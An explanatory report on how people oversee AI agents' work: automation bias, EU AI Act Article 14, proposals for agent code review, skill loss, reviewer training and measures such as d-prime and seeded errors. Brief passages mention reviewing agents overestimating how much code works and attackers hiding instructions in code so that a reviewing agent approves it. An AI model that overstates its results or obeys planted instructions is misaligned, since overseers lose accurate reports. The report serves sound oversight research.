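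An easier way to slow reviewers down is to ask them a question. Mitchell and colleagues suggest prompts such as "what evidence would change your mind?" at important moments, and a separate check before an agent does something with serious consequences. They note early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. Reviewers also get used to prompts, as shown by the 1,053 testers who mostly approved dangerous commands, so employers should probably use prompts for only a few decisions.

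*From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested both explanations and a mild way of making people think before deciding. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, or whether a defendant would reoffend, after seeing a simple AI model's prediction. Some also saw GPT-4's explanation of how each fact about the person might support that prediction. One group got all the explanations at once. Another got them one at a time and had to respond to at least one before deciding. Neither group was significantly more accurate than people who saw only the prediction.

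The researchers had told GPT-4 to justify the model's prediction whether or not it was correct, so even a wrong prediction came with reasons to believe it. An agent that argues for its own conclusion creates the same problem. Showing reasons to doubt the conclusion would probably be more useful. Campagner and colleagues similarly suggest offering alternative hypotheses or showing how reliable the AI is on the case at hand.

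Li and colleagues trained software on how earlier participants had reacted to each explanation, then used it to select which explanations to show. Showing fewer explanations, chosen this way, raised accuracy and reduced over-reliance. To do the same, an employer would need many past cases with known answers and records of how reviewers responded.

The two large reviews of experiments seem to disagree about whether explanations help. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. In 2026 they found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Explanations could produce that result just by persuading people to follow an AI that performs better than they do, without helping them catch its mistakes.

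### Showing the evidence and dividing the work

Source evidence that a reviewer can check quickly is more useful than an argument. The university security analysts used their agent far more once it attached screenshots of the pages it had searched. In the complementarity study, suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by pointing to one idea to look for in a long text. In the formula, good evidence can raise the catch rate, lower the false override rate and reduce the cost of a review all at once.

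Nemo's reviewer could see the policy clause and the weather record beside the agents' conclusions. She would spot a clause about flooding attached to a claim for a power cut, but not an exclusion on a page the agent never opened, so the evidence should also list what the agent searched. Links alone are not enough because a busy reviewer may not follow them.

Another approach is to give the person part of the task instead of the finished answer. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people and AI handled different parts of a task, the combination did better than the stronger of the two working alone. They stress that this association does not prove causation. For instance, an agent might check an injury claim's dates and policy terms while the adjuster phones the claimant and judges her account. The adjuster then contributes information the agent doesn't have and stays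 familiar with the claim.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this a legal duty. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies that provide high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

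These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them, according to the Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of December 2, 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions about public benefits, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

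Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a weak remedy, given the evidence that neither training nor instructions prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A heavy caseload, for example, could lead reviewers to rely too much on even a well-designed system. Article 14 also covers only the risk of relying on AI too much. It guarantees the power to override output but does not mention the harm of overriding correct output.

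It goes further for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If two reviewers as weak as Ana worked independently, and either could reject a match, they would stop 36 percent of false matches, compared with 20 percent for one reviewer, but they would also reject 19 percent of true matches instead of 10. Rejecting more true matches is reasonable if a false one could lead to a wrongful arrest.

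Many systems in this field fall outside the rules. *Essential Services*, a set of examples from the European Commission, says that an AI system that recommends whether someone should get unemployment benefit is high-risk, even though a case handler decides. But the Act's insurance category covers risk assessment and pricing, so it excludes a system that checks health insurance claims. The Commission also exempts AI that only summarises medical reports for a case handler deciding on healthcare benefits, because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports. The exemption relies on handlers reading the original reports, but a busy handler with a good summary has little reason to do so.

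### The case for ending human code review

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents should replace people as the required reviewers of most code. He writes that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their hours on review, and that earlier research at Microsoft suggests reviewers rarely find deep logical errors. Agents, he argues, can check every change against the whole codebase, run the tests and explain the code to anyone who asks.

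He thinks having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. The code looks plausible and the tests pass, so people approve it without checking it closely. As agents write more, the review queue grows and people check even less carefully. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible. An agent would review everything else, and people would step in only when that agent is uncertain.

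Much of this fits the experience of the company that doubled its output, where approvals without comment rose with the workload. But Monperrus presents no new experiment, and evidence that people review badly doesn't prove that agents review well. When Kaddour and colleagues tested agents as reviewers of finished code, the agents overestimated how much of it worked by a factor of about two or more. People can't rely on such agents to flag their own uncertainty.

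Monperrus expects agents to miss some defects and proposes requiring several agents, preferably built on different models, to agree before a change goes through. This works only if the agents make different mistakes. When Kaddour's team asked models from three companies to predict whether an agent would succeed at a task, all three agreed 87 percent of the time, and only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct. Telling the models to look for problems reduced agreement to 44 percent of cases and raised the share of correct agreements to 38 percent. These results probably understate how well agents can review, since the tasks were hard, better models now exist, and the agents could not run the tests. They are still a good reason to measure how often reviewing agents make the same mistake before relying on their agreement.

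An attacker can also hide instructions in code to persuade a reviewing agent to approve it. Monperrus concedes that nobody has a complete defence against this and that human reviewers don't have the same weakness. He also accepts that teams would lose some of the informal conversation through which developers learn from one another, and suggests replacing it with mentoring and pair programming.

The review formula helps to show where Monperrus and his critics disagree. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes contain a defect, and a reviewing agent stops 80 of them without blocking any good changes. Of the 920 changes left, 20 are defective, or about 2 percent. Suppose also that a missed defect costs $5,000 on average, a developer's mistaken objection wastes $100 of a colleague's time, and each review takes half an hour and costs $50. A developer who catches 70 percent of the remaining defects and wrongly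 objects to 5 percent of good changes saves about $71 per change before the cost of her review, so the review is worthwhile. If she catches only 20 percent, she saves about $17, and it isn't. Monperrus in effect assumes that most developers now catch closer to 20 percent than 70 percent of the defects that agents miss, but neither he nor his critics have measured this.

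## Training reviewers and keeping their skills

Helping reviewers catch a larger share of agents' errors means teaching beginners a job that agents now largely do, and keeping experienced people skilled at work they do less often.

### What a reviewer has to know

Hashish writes in Claims Journal that almost nobody formally teaches adjusters how to question AI. In Hashish's example, an adjuster looks at the scans and overrules a tool that found a soft-tissue injury, such as a sprained neck, with 87 percent confidence. She might value the claim as a fracture instead.

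A reviewer has to know the work itself. Scans of healthy middle-aged necks often show worn discs, and a reviewer who has seen few such scans might mistake ordinary wear for damage from a crash. She also has to know when to ask a doctor.

It helps her to know where the tool tends to fail. If it often overlooks records that arrive late, she should look for a scan taken two weeks after the crash. She should also understand that if the 87 percent figure is accurate, about 13 in every 100 such drivers have some other injury. She can therefore overrule the tool without believing that it has malfunctioned.

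Then she has to test the doubtful answer. She can open the radiologist's report and check whether the tool had it. Rereading the tool's summary won't help if the summary leaves out the fracture.

Finally, she has to record the disagreement so that a stranger can follow it. A good note would give the tool's answer, the date of the scan, what the radiologist found and why that finding changes the value of the claim. A note containing only "Disagree with AI" would be useless to a colleague, or to a lawyer reading it two years later.

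Knowing the work seems to matter a great deal. In its study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had an AI model rate how much each user knew about the task. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts succeeded 15 percent of the time and novices 4 percent, counting only successes confirmed by evidence such as passing tests. Novices gave up without any code in 19 percent of these sessions, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. Expertise meant knowledge of the task rather than programming skill, so an accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to follow and noticed the case it got wrong.

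Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, which suggests an employer doesn't need a team of experts. But the model rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected the agent, so the ratings partly reflect skill at reviewing.

### The lost apprenticeship

Hashish writes that ten years ago, a first-year adjuster would close 40 soft-tissue claims from car accidents before handling a complex injury. Those files taught her what a normal claim looks like, so she could later sense that something was wrong before she could explain why. Now that AI handles the simple files, a beginner's first real case is often a hard one.

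The consulting firm BCG makes the same argument about underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts. In its example, an underwriter who once reviewed 200 straightforward applications a month would handle 10 or 15 unusual ones instead. The claims company Sedgwick (2026) adds that beginners learned by drafting reports and talking to senior colleagues. It describes a junior adjuster who photographed the damage at a major loss and learned far more from the conversation afterwards. Remote work has also made such conversations harder to arrange.

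*The Adjuster Role Is Changing, and Training Needs to Account for It*, by Gina Reyes, head of claims at the insurer Openly, cites figures from Deloitte's interviews with 17 chief claims officers. About 20 percent of adjusters leave each year. Insurers spend $8,000 to $10,000 training each new one, mostly in rules, software and procedures. Those that rely heavily on underprepared adjusters report paying up to 20 percent more on claims. That last figure is the closest of these to a measure of what missing skill costs, but it is the insurers' own estimate, and insurers with inexperienced staff may pay more for other reasons.

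These writers know the trade, though BCG sells advice on reorganising it. None of them compares adjusters who learned on simple files with those who didn't. The fall in junior job postings is consistent with their argument but can't replace that comparison.

If they are right, reviewers could rely on agents too little as well as too much. Suppose 5 in 100 ordinary claims have a serious problem, compared with 50 in 100 of the claims that an agent passes to people. A beginner who has seen only the claims the agent passes on may expect problems everywhere and start to challenge sound claims.

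The argument depends on people learning less from routine work when AI does it for them. Researchers have tested this in programming and medicine. They have also studied whether experts lose skills they already have. Experts who do may only need practice, whereas people who never learned the work need teaching.

### Never acquiring a skill

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

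Participants with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and weren't significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, which is much of what a code reviewer does. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one, and had to solve them on their own.

How people used the assistant also mattered:

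| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
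| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people in the last row let the assistant write the code and still did best, so what they did afterwards may matter more than who wrote the code. But that row includes only two people, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners to begin with.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke accepts that people learn less when they hand a whole task to AI, but objects to the finding about speed. Half of the AI group retyped some or all of the assistant's code instead of pasting it, and he calculates that without them the AI group was 25 percent faster. He also points out that GPT-4o was already an old model, and that someone who works faster gets more chances to learn. A programmer who learns 75 percent as much from each task would have to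 finish a third more tasks to learn the same amount. This assumes that learning adds up from task to task, but someone who hands over every task may learn the same superficial things from the tenth as from the first.

The experiment lasted about an hour, and nobody needed Trio for their job. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to leave people knowing even less than a chat assistant does, because agents require less of them. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents let students finish tasks without understanding the code.

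AI can also teach. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that unrestricted AI tutoring raised scores on an unaided exam by 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile. It also describes a programming trial in which students with AI did better on the exercise but learned no more than those without it. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found significant gains in programming courses only when students could still use AI in the test. That dependence matters to employers even though their staff will have AI at work, because a reviewer has to judge the AI's answer, and asking the same AI is a poor way to do it.

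### Giving up sooner

Checking a doubtful answer takes persistence as well as knowledge. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants solved a series of problems with a GPT-5-based assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem.

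| Last three problems | Solved after using AI | Solved by those who never had it | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by those who never had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass that test by asking the AI. In all, the researchers excluded 6 of the 191 people in the AI group and 43 of the 163 in the other group. The second experiment used a test beforehand instead. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

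In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for people who had asked for hints or clarification. Like the programmers, participants chose how to use AI, so how they used it may not have caused the difference.

Participants who had used the chatbot had missed some practice, and may also have been less willing to make an effort. They are very unlikely to have forgotten fractions in ten or fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take. The effect might be weaker in a job, because participants' pay didn't depend on correct answers, and it might not last until the next day, because they did the final problems right after losing access to the AI. If it does carry over, a reviewer who has approved 50 easy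 cases could be quicker to give up on one that needs half an hour of investigation.

### Losing a skill

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy at four Polish centres, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025). In late 2021, the centres introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

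The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised and suspected that over-reliance was partly to blame.

Other explanations are possible, because the doctors examined different patients before and after. The researchers adjusted for differences they could measure, but didn't report how long doctors spent looking. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Osmani also doubts that people with decades of experience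 could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

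| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after using the AI than before.

The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would do little to reassure an insurer whose adjusters, like the Polish doctors, still use AI for some of their work, handling some claims with an agent and some without.

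The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a real loss of skill. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 percent to roughly 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors would probably have improved over the years anyway, which could hide some harm, and one of them did only 14 examinations in the last phase. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that existing studies don't establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is.

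Beginners may even learn from this kind of software. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI detection later did better on their own than those who had trained without it, although the study covered only six doctors. The software marks a spot on the screen while the trainee steers the instrument and studies the same picture. When an agent settles a claim by itself, a beginner doesn't get to study the case alongside it.

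### Which training helps with what

No single kind of training deals with all these problems:

| Training | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Experiencing the system's failures | Complacency | A small experiment, with a benefit for one kind of error |
| Practice on seeded errors | Not recognising the agent's typical mistakes | Indirect |
| Regular work without the agent | Losing a skill | Indirect and mixed |
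| Simulated or closed files | Never learning what is normal, or never meeting rare cases | Practice in other industries |
| Supervised apprenticeship | Never acquiring judgement | Practitioners' experience |

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the aid miss faults, while others only heard that it might fail. Those who had seen it fail became less complacent about the alarms and overlooked fewer faults that the aid had missed. But they accepted wrong diagnoses just as readily as the other participants did.

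They seem to have learned about the failure they saw without becoming more careful in general. An insurer whose agent sometimes overlooks documents and sometimes misreads them should therefore let trainees experience both kinds of error. Warning trainees about the errors is a poor substitute for experiencing them. Sánchez cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled doctors who had training in AI literacy.

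Seeded errors can provide this experience without waiting for real failures. Mitchell and colleagues propose treating a missed seeded error as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, different work or retraining. The explanation matters most for teaching. An adjuster who has just approved a claim with a missing scan should see at once where the scan should have been and which check would have shown that it was missing. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed more hidden defects after seeing their first results.

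Airline pilots practise flying by hand so that they can still do it when the autopilot can't. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same for people who oversee agents, but don't test it. But in the Polish study, doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without the software after it arrived, and their detection rate on those fell. If the software caused the decline, regular unaided work didn't prevent it. Such work might help more with feedback, for example if a colleague checked the adjuster's hand-worked claims against the original documents.

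Practicing without the agent also takes extra time. If a claim takes 5 minutes to review and 30 to work by hand, doing one claim in 20 by hand raises the time for all 20 from 100 minutes to 125. If the employer picks the hand-worked claims at random, it can use them to audit the agent as well.

None of this helps a beginner, who has no skill to maintain. BCG points to nuclear plants, where operators may go years without an emergency and train for one on simulators. An insurer could similarly give a new adjuster the original documents from 40 closed soft-tissue claims, have her decide each one, and then show her what an experienced colleague decided and why. Most of the claims should be ordinary, so that she learns what an ordinary claim looks like. But she can't learn from a file how to judge a claimant's voice on the phone, and Bainbridge noted that nobody can simulate a fault they don't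 know about.

An experienced colleague can fill some of those gaps. Sedgwick values senior adjusters' comments on draft reports, which show a beginner whether she noticed the main issue and whether the evidence supports her conclusion. Openly recommends meetings where adjusters work through difficult claims together. Both take time from the experienced adjusters an insurer can least spare. The agent could do some of the teaching if the beginner decides a claim first and then asks it to explain any difference between its decision and hers, which is closer to how the better learners in Shen and Tamkin's study used their assistant. The agent's explanations may be wrong, though, so someone experienced still has to check some of them.

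### Training people to be too suspicious

Training against over-reliance can make reviewers too distrustful. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that an aid's failures affected people more than good experiences with it did. A course made up mostly of failures could therefore leave reviewers with a distrust that persists through months of good results.

Suppose a course raises an adjuster's catch rate from 40 to 60 percent, but also raises her false override rate from 2 to 5 percent. The effect on 1,000 claims depends on the agent:

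| Agent's error rate | Extra errors she catches | Extra correct answers she overturns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 29 | 25 more wrong decisions |
| 20% | 40 | 24 | 16 fewer wrong decisions |

With the better agent, a course that looks like a success on a test of seeded errors makes her work worse.

Practice cases should therefore include plenty of correct answers, and trainees should be told which ones they wrongly reject. Matching the agent's real error rate would make training slow, because at 2 percent a trainee would review an average of 50 claims for each mistake. An instructor can include mistakes more often and tell trainees how rare they are in real work, although trainees may remember the mistakes better than the rate. The adjuster who learned to find a fracture that the tool had missed also needs to see scans where the discs are only worn and the tool is right.

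## Measuring how well a reviewer performs

A training course can raise the share of errors a reviewer catches and still make her work worse, because she may also spoil more of the agent's correct work. An employer therefore needs to measure both. Office software usually records only how many cases she closed, how long they took, and how often she agreed with the agent.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

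Suppose Maria and Owen each review 1,000 outputs from an agent that got 50 of them wrong. Each of them overrides 50.

| | Maria | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Time per output | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Agreement with the agent | 95% | 95% |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 10 of 950 | 45 of 950 |
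| Errors left | 20 | 90 |

A manager would normally see only the first four rows, which are the same for Maria and Owen. Maria cuts the number of errors from 50 to 20. Owen raises it to 90, so his employer would do better without his review.

Overall accuracy is also a poor guide when errors are rare. Maria's final decisions are 98 percent right and Owen's are 91 percent right, but a person who approved everything unread would score 95 percent. That person would also agree with the agent every time and close more cases than Maria or Owen. Even so, 16 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported accuracy. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer.

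Approving work is the quickest way for a reviewer to raise a count of closed cases or merged pull requests, so both counts are weak measures of performance. Time per case is hard to interpret because a slow reviewer may be thorough or confused. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. Participants found errors faster with the display and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

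### Skill and readiness to override

Maria's catch rate is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent, and her false override rate is 10 out of 950, or 1.1 percent. Owen's rates are 10 percent and 4.7 percent. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

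The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(2.3%) is about −2. The theory assumes that the reviewer feels some doubt about every output, that she feels more on average about wrong ones, and that she overrides an output when her doubt passes a threshold. The measure d′ is the distance between her average doubt about wrong outputs and her average doubt about right ones.

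- Maria: 0.84 − (−2.31) = 3.15
- Owen: −1.28 − (−1.67) = 0.39

A reviewer with a d′ of 0 is as likely to override a right output as a wrong one, so Owen is only slightly better than someone who overrides outputs at random.

A separate measure, the criterion, describes how readily a reviewer overrides:

criterion = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]

A higher criterion means the reviewer is more reluctant to override. Maria's criterion is 0.73 and Owen's is 1.48, although they override equally often. Owen can barely tell wrong outputs from right ones, so to override only 5 percent of them he must be waiting for an unusually strong doubt.

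Low sensitivity and a badly placed threshold need different remedies. A reluctant reviewer and an eager one might both have a d′ of 2. With a criterion of 1, the reluctant reviewer catches 50 percent of errors and wrongly overturns 2.3 percent of right answers. With a criterion of 0, the eager one catches 84 percent of errors and wrongly overturns 16 percent of right answers. On the same 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, the reluctant reviewer would leave about 47 errors and the eager one about 159, including the right answers they overturned. Telling the eager reviewer that 19 outputs in 20 are right would help her more than practice at spotting errors.

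How much doubt should lead a reviewer to override an output depends on how common errors are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the best threshold. If 5 percent of outputs are wrong, and missing an error is as bad as overriding a correct output, a reviewer should override only when what she has noticed is at least 19 times as likely in a wrong output as in a right one. If missing an error is ten times as bad, 1.9 times is enough.

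d′ can't be calculated for a reviewer who catches 20 errors out of 20, because *z*(100%) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total, which gives 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6 percent. A single d′ can also hide a weakness. An adjuster might notice every wrong date but never a missing exclusion, so an employer should keep separate catch rates for the kinds of error that matter most.

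### What the reviewer would have decided alone

A reviewer who accepts a right answer may have judged it well, or she may simply have had the same answer in mind. To separate these, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that take account of what a person thought before seeing the AI's advice:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which she switched to the right answer.
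- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer.

Radiologists who read knee scans with an AI had a relative self-reliance of 91 percent but a relative AI reliance of only 16 percent, so warning them about automation bias would have addressed the wrong problem.

To calculate these measures, an employer needs the reviewer's first answer, the agent's answer, the final answer and the correct answer. Ordinary review produces no first answer. An insurer could ask reviewers for a first answer on, say, one claim in 20, which would keep the extra work small.

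Schemmer and colleagues exclude every case where the person's first answer matches the AI's, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. That makes sense in a study of reliance, but the measures therefore omit errors that the reviewer and the agent share. Reviewers are especially likely to miss those errors, so an employer would still need the ordinary catch rate.

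Merging the two measures into one score is risky. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. The improvement came from participants accepting more correct advice. They overrode wrong advice in 37.7 percent of cases with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer trade-off. Explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only listed the important features, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

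Researchers count over-reliance in different ways. According to Raees and Papangelis, ten of the 22 experiments took the traditional view, in which accepting any wrong answer is over-reliance. Ten used Schemmer's approach, which counts only cases where the person had been right beforehand. If a reviewer accepts ten wrong answers but had been right beforehand in only four of those cases, she has over-relied ten times by the traditional method and four times by Schemmer's. The remaining two experiments asked whether the technology's influence had helped or harmed the decision. An employer that compares its staff with a published figure needs to know which method produced it.

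The review also found that most of these measures assume a fixed right answer that people can either accept or reject. Such measures don't fit the case of an analyst who keeps an agent's figures but rewrites its conclusion.

### Finding out which outputs were wrong

All these measures depend on knowing whether the reviewed work was correct. To establish that, an employer can plant errors, have someone repeat the work, or wait for mistakes to be discovered.

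The quickest way to measure a reviewer's performance is to plant errors in the work and count how many the reviewer catches. The errors should resemble mistakes the agent makes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a useful list for financial analysis: a figure from an old period, a year-to-date figure in place of a quarterly one, another company's figure, swapped digits, and a ratio with the wrong numerator. The AI reviewers in the study caught a third of the errors when they could look up one line in the company's accounts, and all of them when they could look up nine, which was enough to check every line. Errors like these mostly measure whether a reviewer checked the figures against the accounts, and wouldn't show whether an analyst would notice that a correct total answers the wrong question.

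Peh and colleagues recommend that the known right answers include some that are surprising but true, because otherwise people can score well by doubting everything. Someone also has to make sure that no planted claim gets paid and no planted bug gets merged.

In a blind second review, a colleague judges real cases without seeing what the first reviewer decided. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of AI decisions in medicine, sets out a careful version. It sorts cases into groups, draws a random sample from each and hides which system and which version of the oversight produced each case. If one in ten of a group's cases is sampled, each sampled case counts as ten in the results. Senior reviewers also recheck a random 10 percent of the cases that would not otherwise reach them.

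Sampling works less well for a good reviewer than for a bad one. Suppose a colleague rechecks all 50 of Maria's overrides and 95 of the 950 outputs she accepted. Only 10 of those 950 are wrong, so the sample will contain about one. Maria's true catch rate is 80 percent, but the estimate will be 100 percent if the sample contains no errors and 67 percent if it contains two.

Second reviewers also make mistakes. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three expert social scientists judged 280 AI-assisted research runs without knowing which set-up had produced them. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each expert had failed 30 percent of the runs, two experts would have disagreed on about 14 of every 100. Reviewers agree more easily on matters of fact. When Ding and colleagues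 had a second person recheck their classifications of research agents, the two sets matched more closely on which files were public than on how independently the systems worked. An employer should therefore send disagreements to a third person rather than assume that the second reviewer is right.

Appeals, reopened claims and software faults take no extra work to collect, but they arrive late and are incomplete. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording, for each AI-generated output, whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, and whether each defect was found during review, between review and release, or after release. If a team finds 30 defects in review and 10 later, its catch rate appears to be 75 percent, but the real rate is lower if some defects are still undiscovered. Last month's reviews will also look better than last year's because their defects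 have had less time to appear, so a fair comparison counts only defects found within a set period after each review, such as 90 days. The paper rates the feasibility of keeping this record as low to moderate, partly because people and agents often write parts of the same output.

Outcomes also reveal wrongful refusals more readily than overpayments, which customers seldom report. A dashboard that compares AI output with claim outcomes, as at Allianz, can show that an agent has suddenly changed its behaviour. But it can't show that an adjuster approved a wrong payment if it treats the approved payment as the outcome, because the agent and the adjuster will then both appear to have been right.

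Even a correct catch rate describes only the cases a reviewer sees. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a system for US food benefits in which AI flags 80 percent of the errors it could detect and staff correct 80 percent of those it flags. The staff would score well on the cases they saw, but they would correct only 64 of every 100 detectable errors. The simulation also tested combining AI flags with ordinary review, which can find errors in cases the AI did not flag. When the staff's success rate rose from 60 to 100 percent, the number of jurisdictions that met their target rose from 17 to 21 with AI flags alone and from 24 to 27 with the combination.

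### How many seeded errors are enough

A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 seeded errors has a measured catch rate of 80 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 58 to 92 percent, so she might be mediocre or excellent. A colleague who catches 12 of 20 has an interval of about 39 to 78 percent, so the employer can't be confident that the colleague is worse. If the first reviewer caught 80 of 100 errors instead, her interval would narrow to between 71 and 87 percent.

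Airports have more experience measuring reviewers' performance than anyone else. Their X-ray machines insert images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of real bags, record whether the security officer notices them, and give the officer immediate feedback. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years.

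Researchers wanted to know how many inserted images it takes to separate good officers from poor ones. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. It should be at least 0.7 for a first impression or for comparing groups, and at least 0.8, ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for someone.

| Reliability | Inserted images needed per officer |
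|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 to 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 to 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 to 728 |

The ranges come from eight half-year periods. More images were needed towards the end because the average officer was noticing over 90 percent of them, which left little room for officers to differ. Officers may have become more skilled, or they may have seen the same images too often. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90 percent.

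Claims could need more or fewer tests than bags, but a reviewer who handles 50 claims a day, one of them seeded, would take around eight months to see 159 seeded claims.

The inserted images are often unrealistic. In earlier research, officers at an international airport thought about a third of them looked artificial. But scores on them did predict who would find real prohibited items when the airport sent people through security with such items in their bags. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on the inserted images had nearly 50 percent better odds of finding the real item. Overall, officers found 79 percent of the real items, a lower rate than for the inserted images. A catch rate on seeded errors is therefore better for comparing reviewers, or for tracking one over time, than for estimating how many real errors get through.

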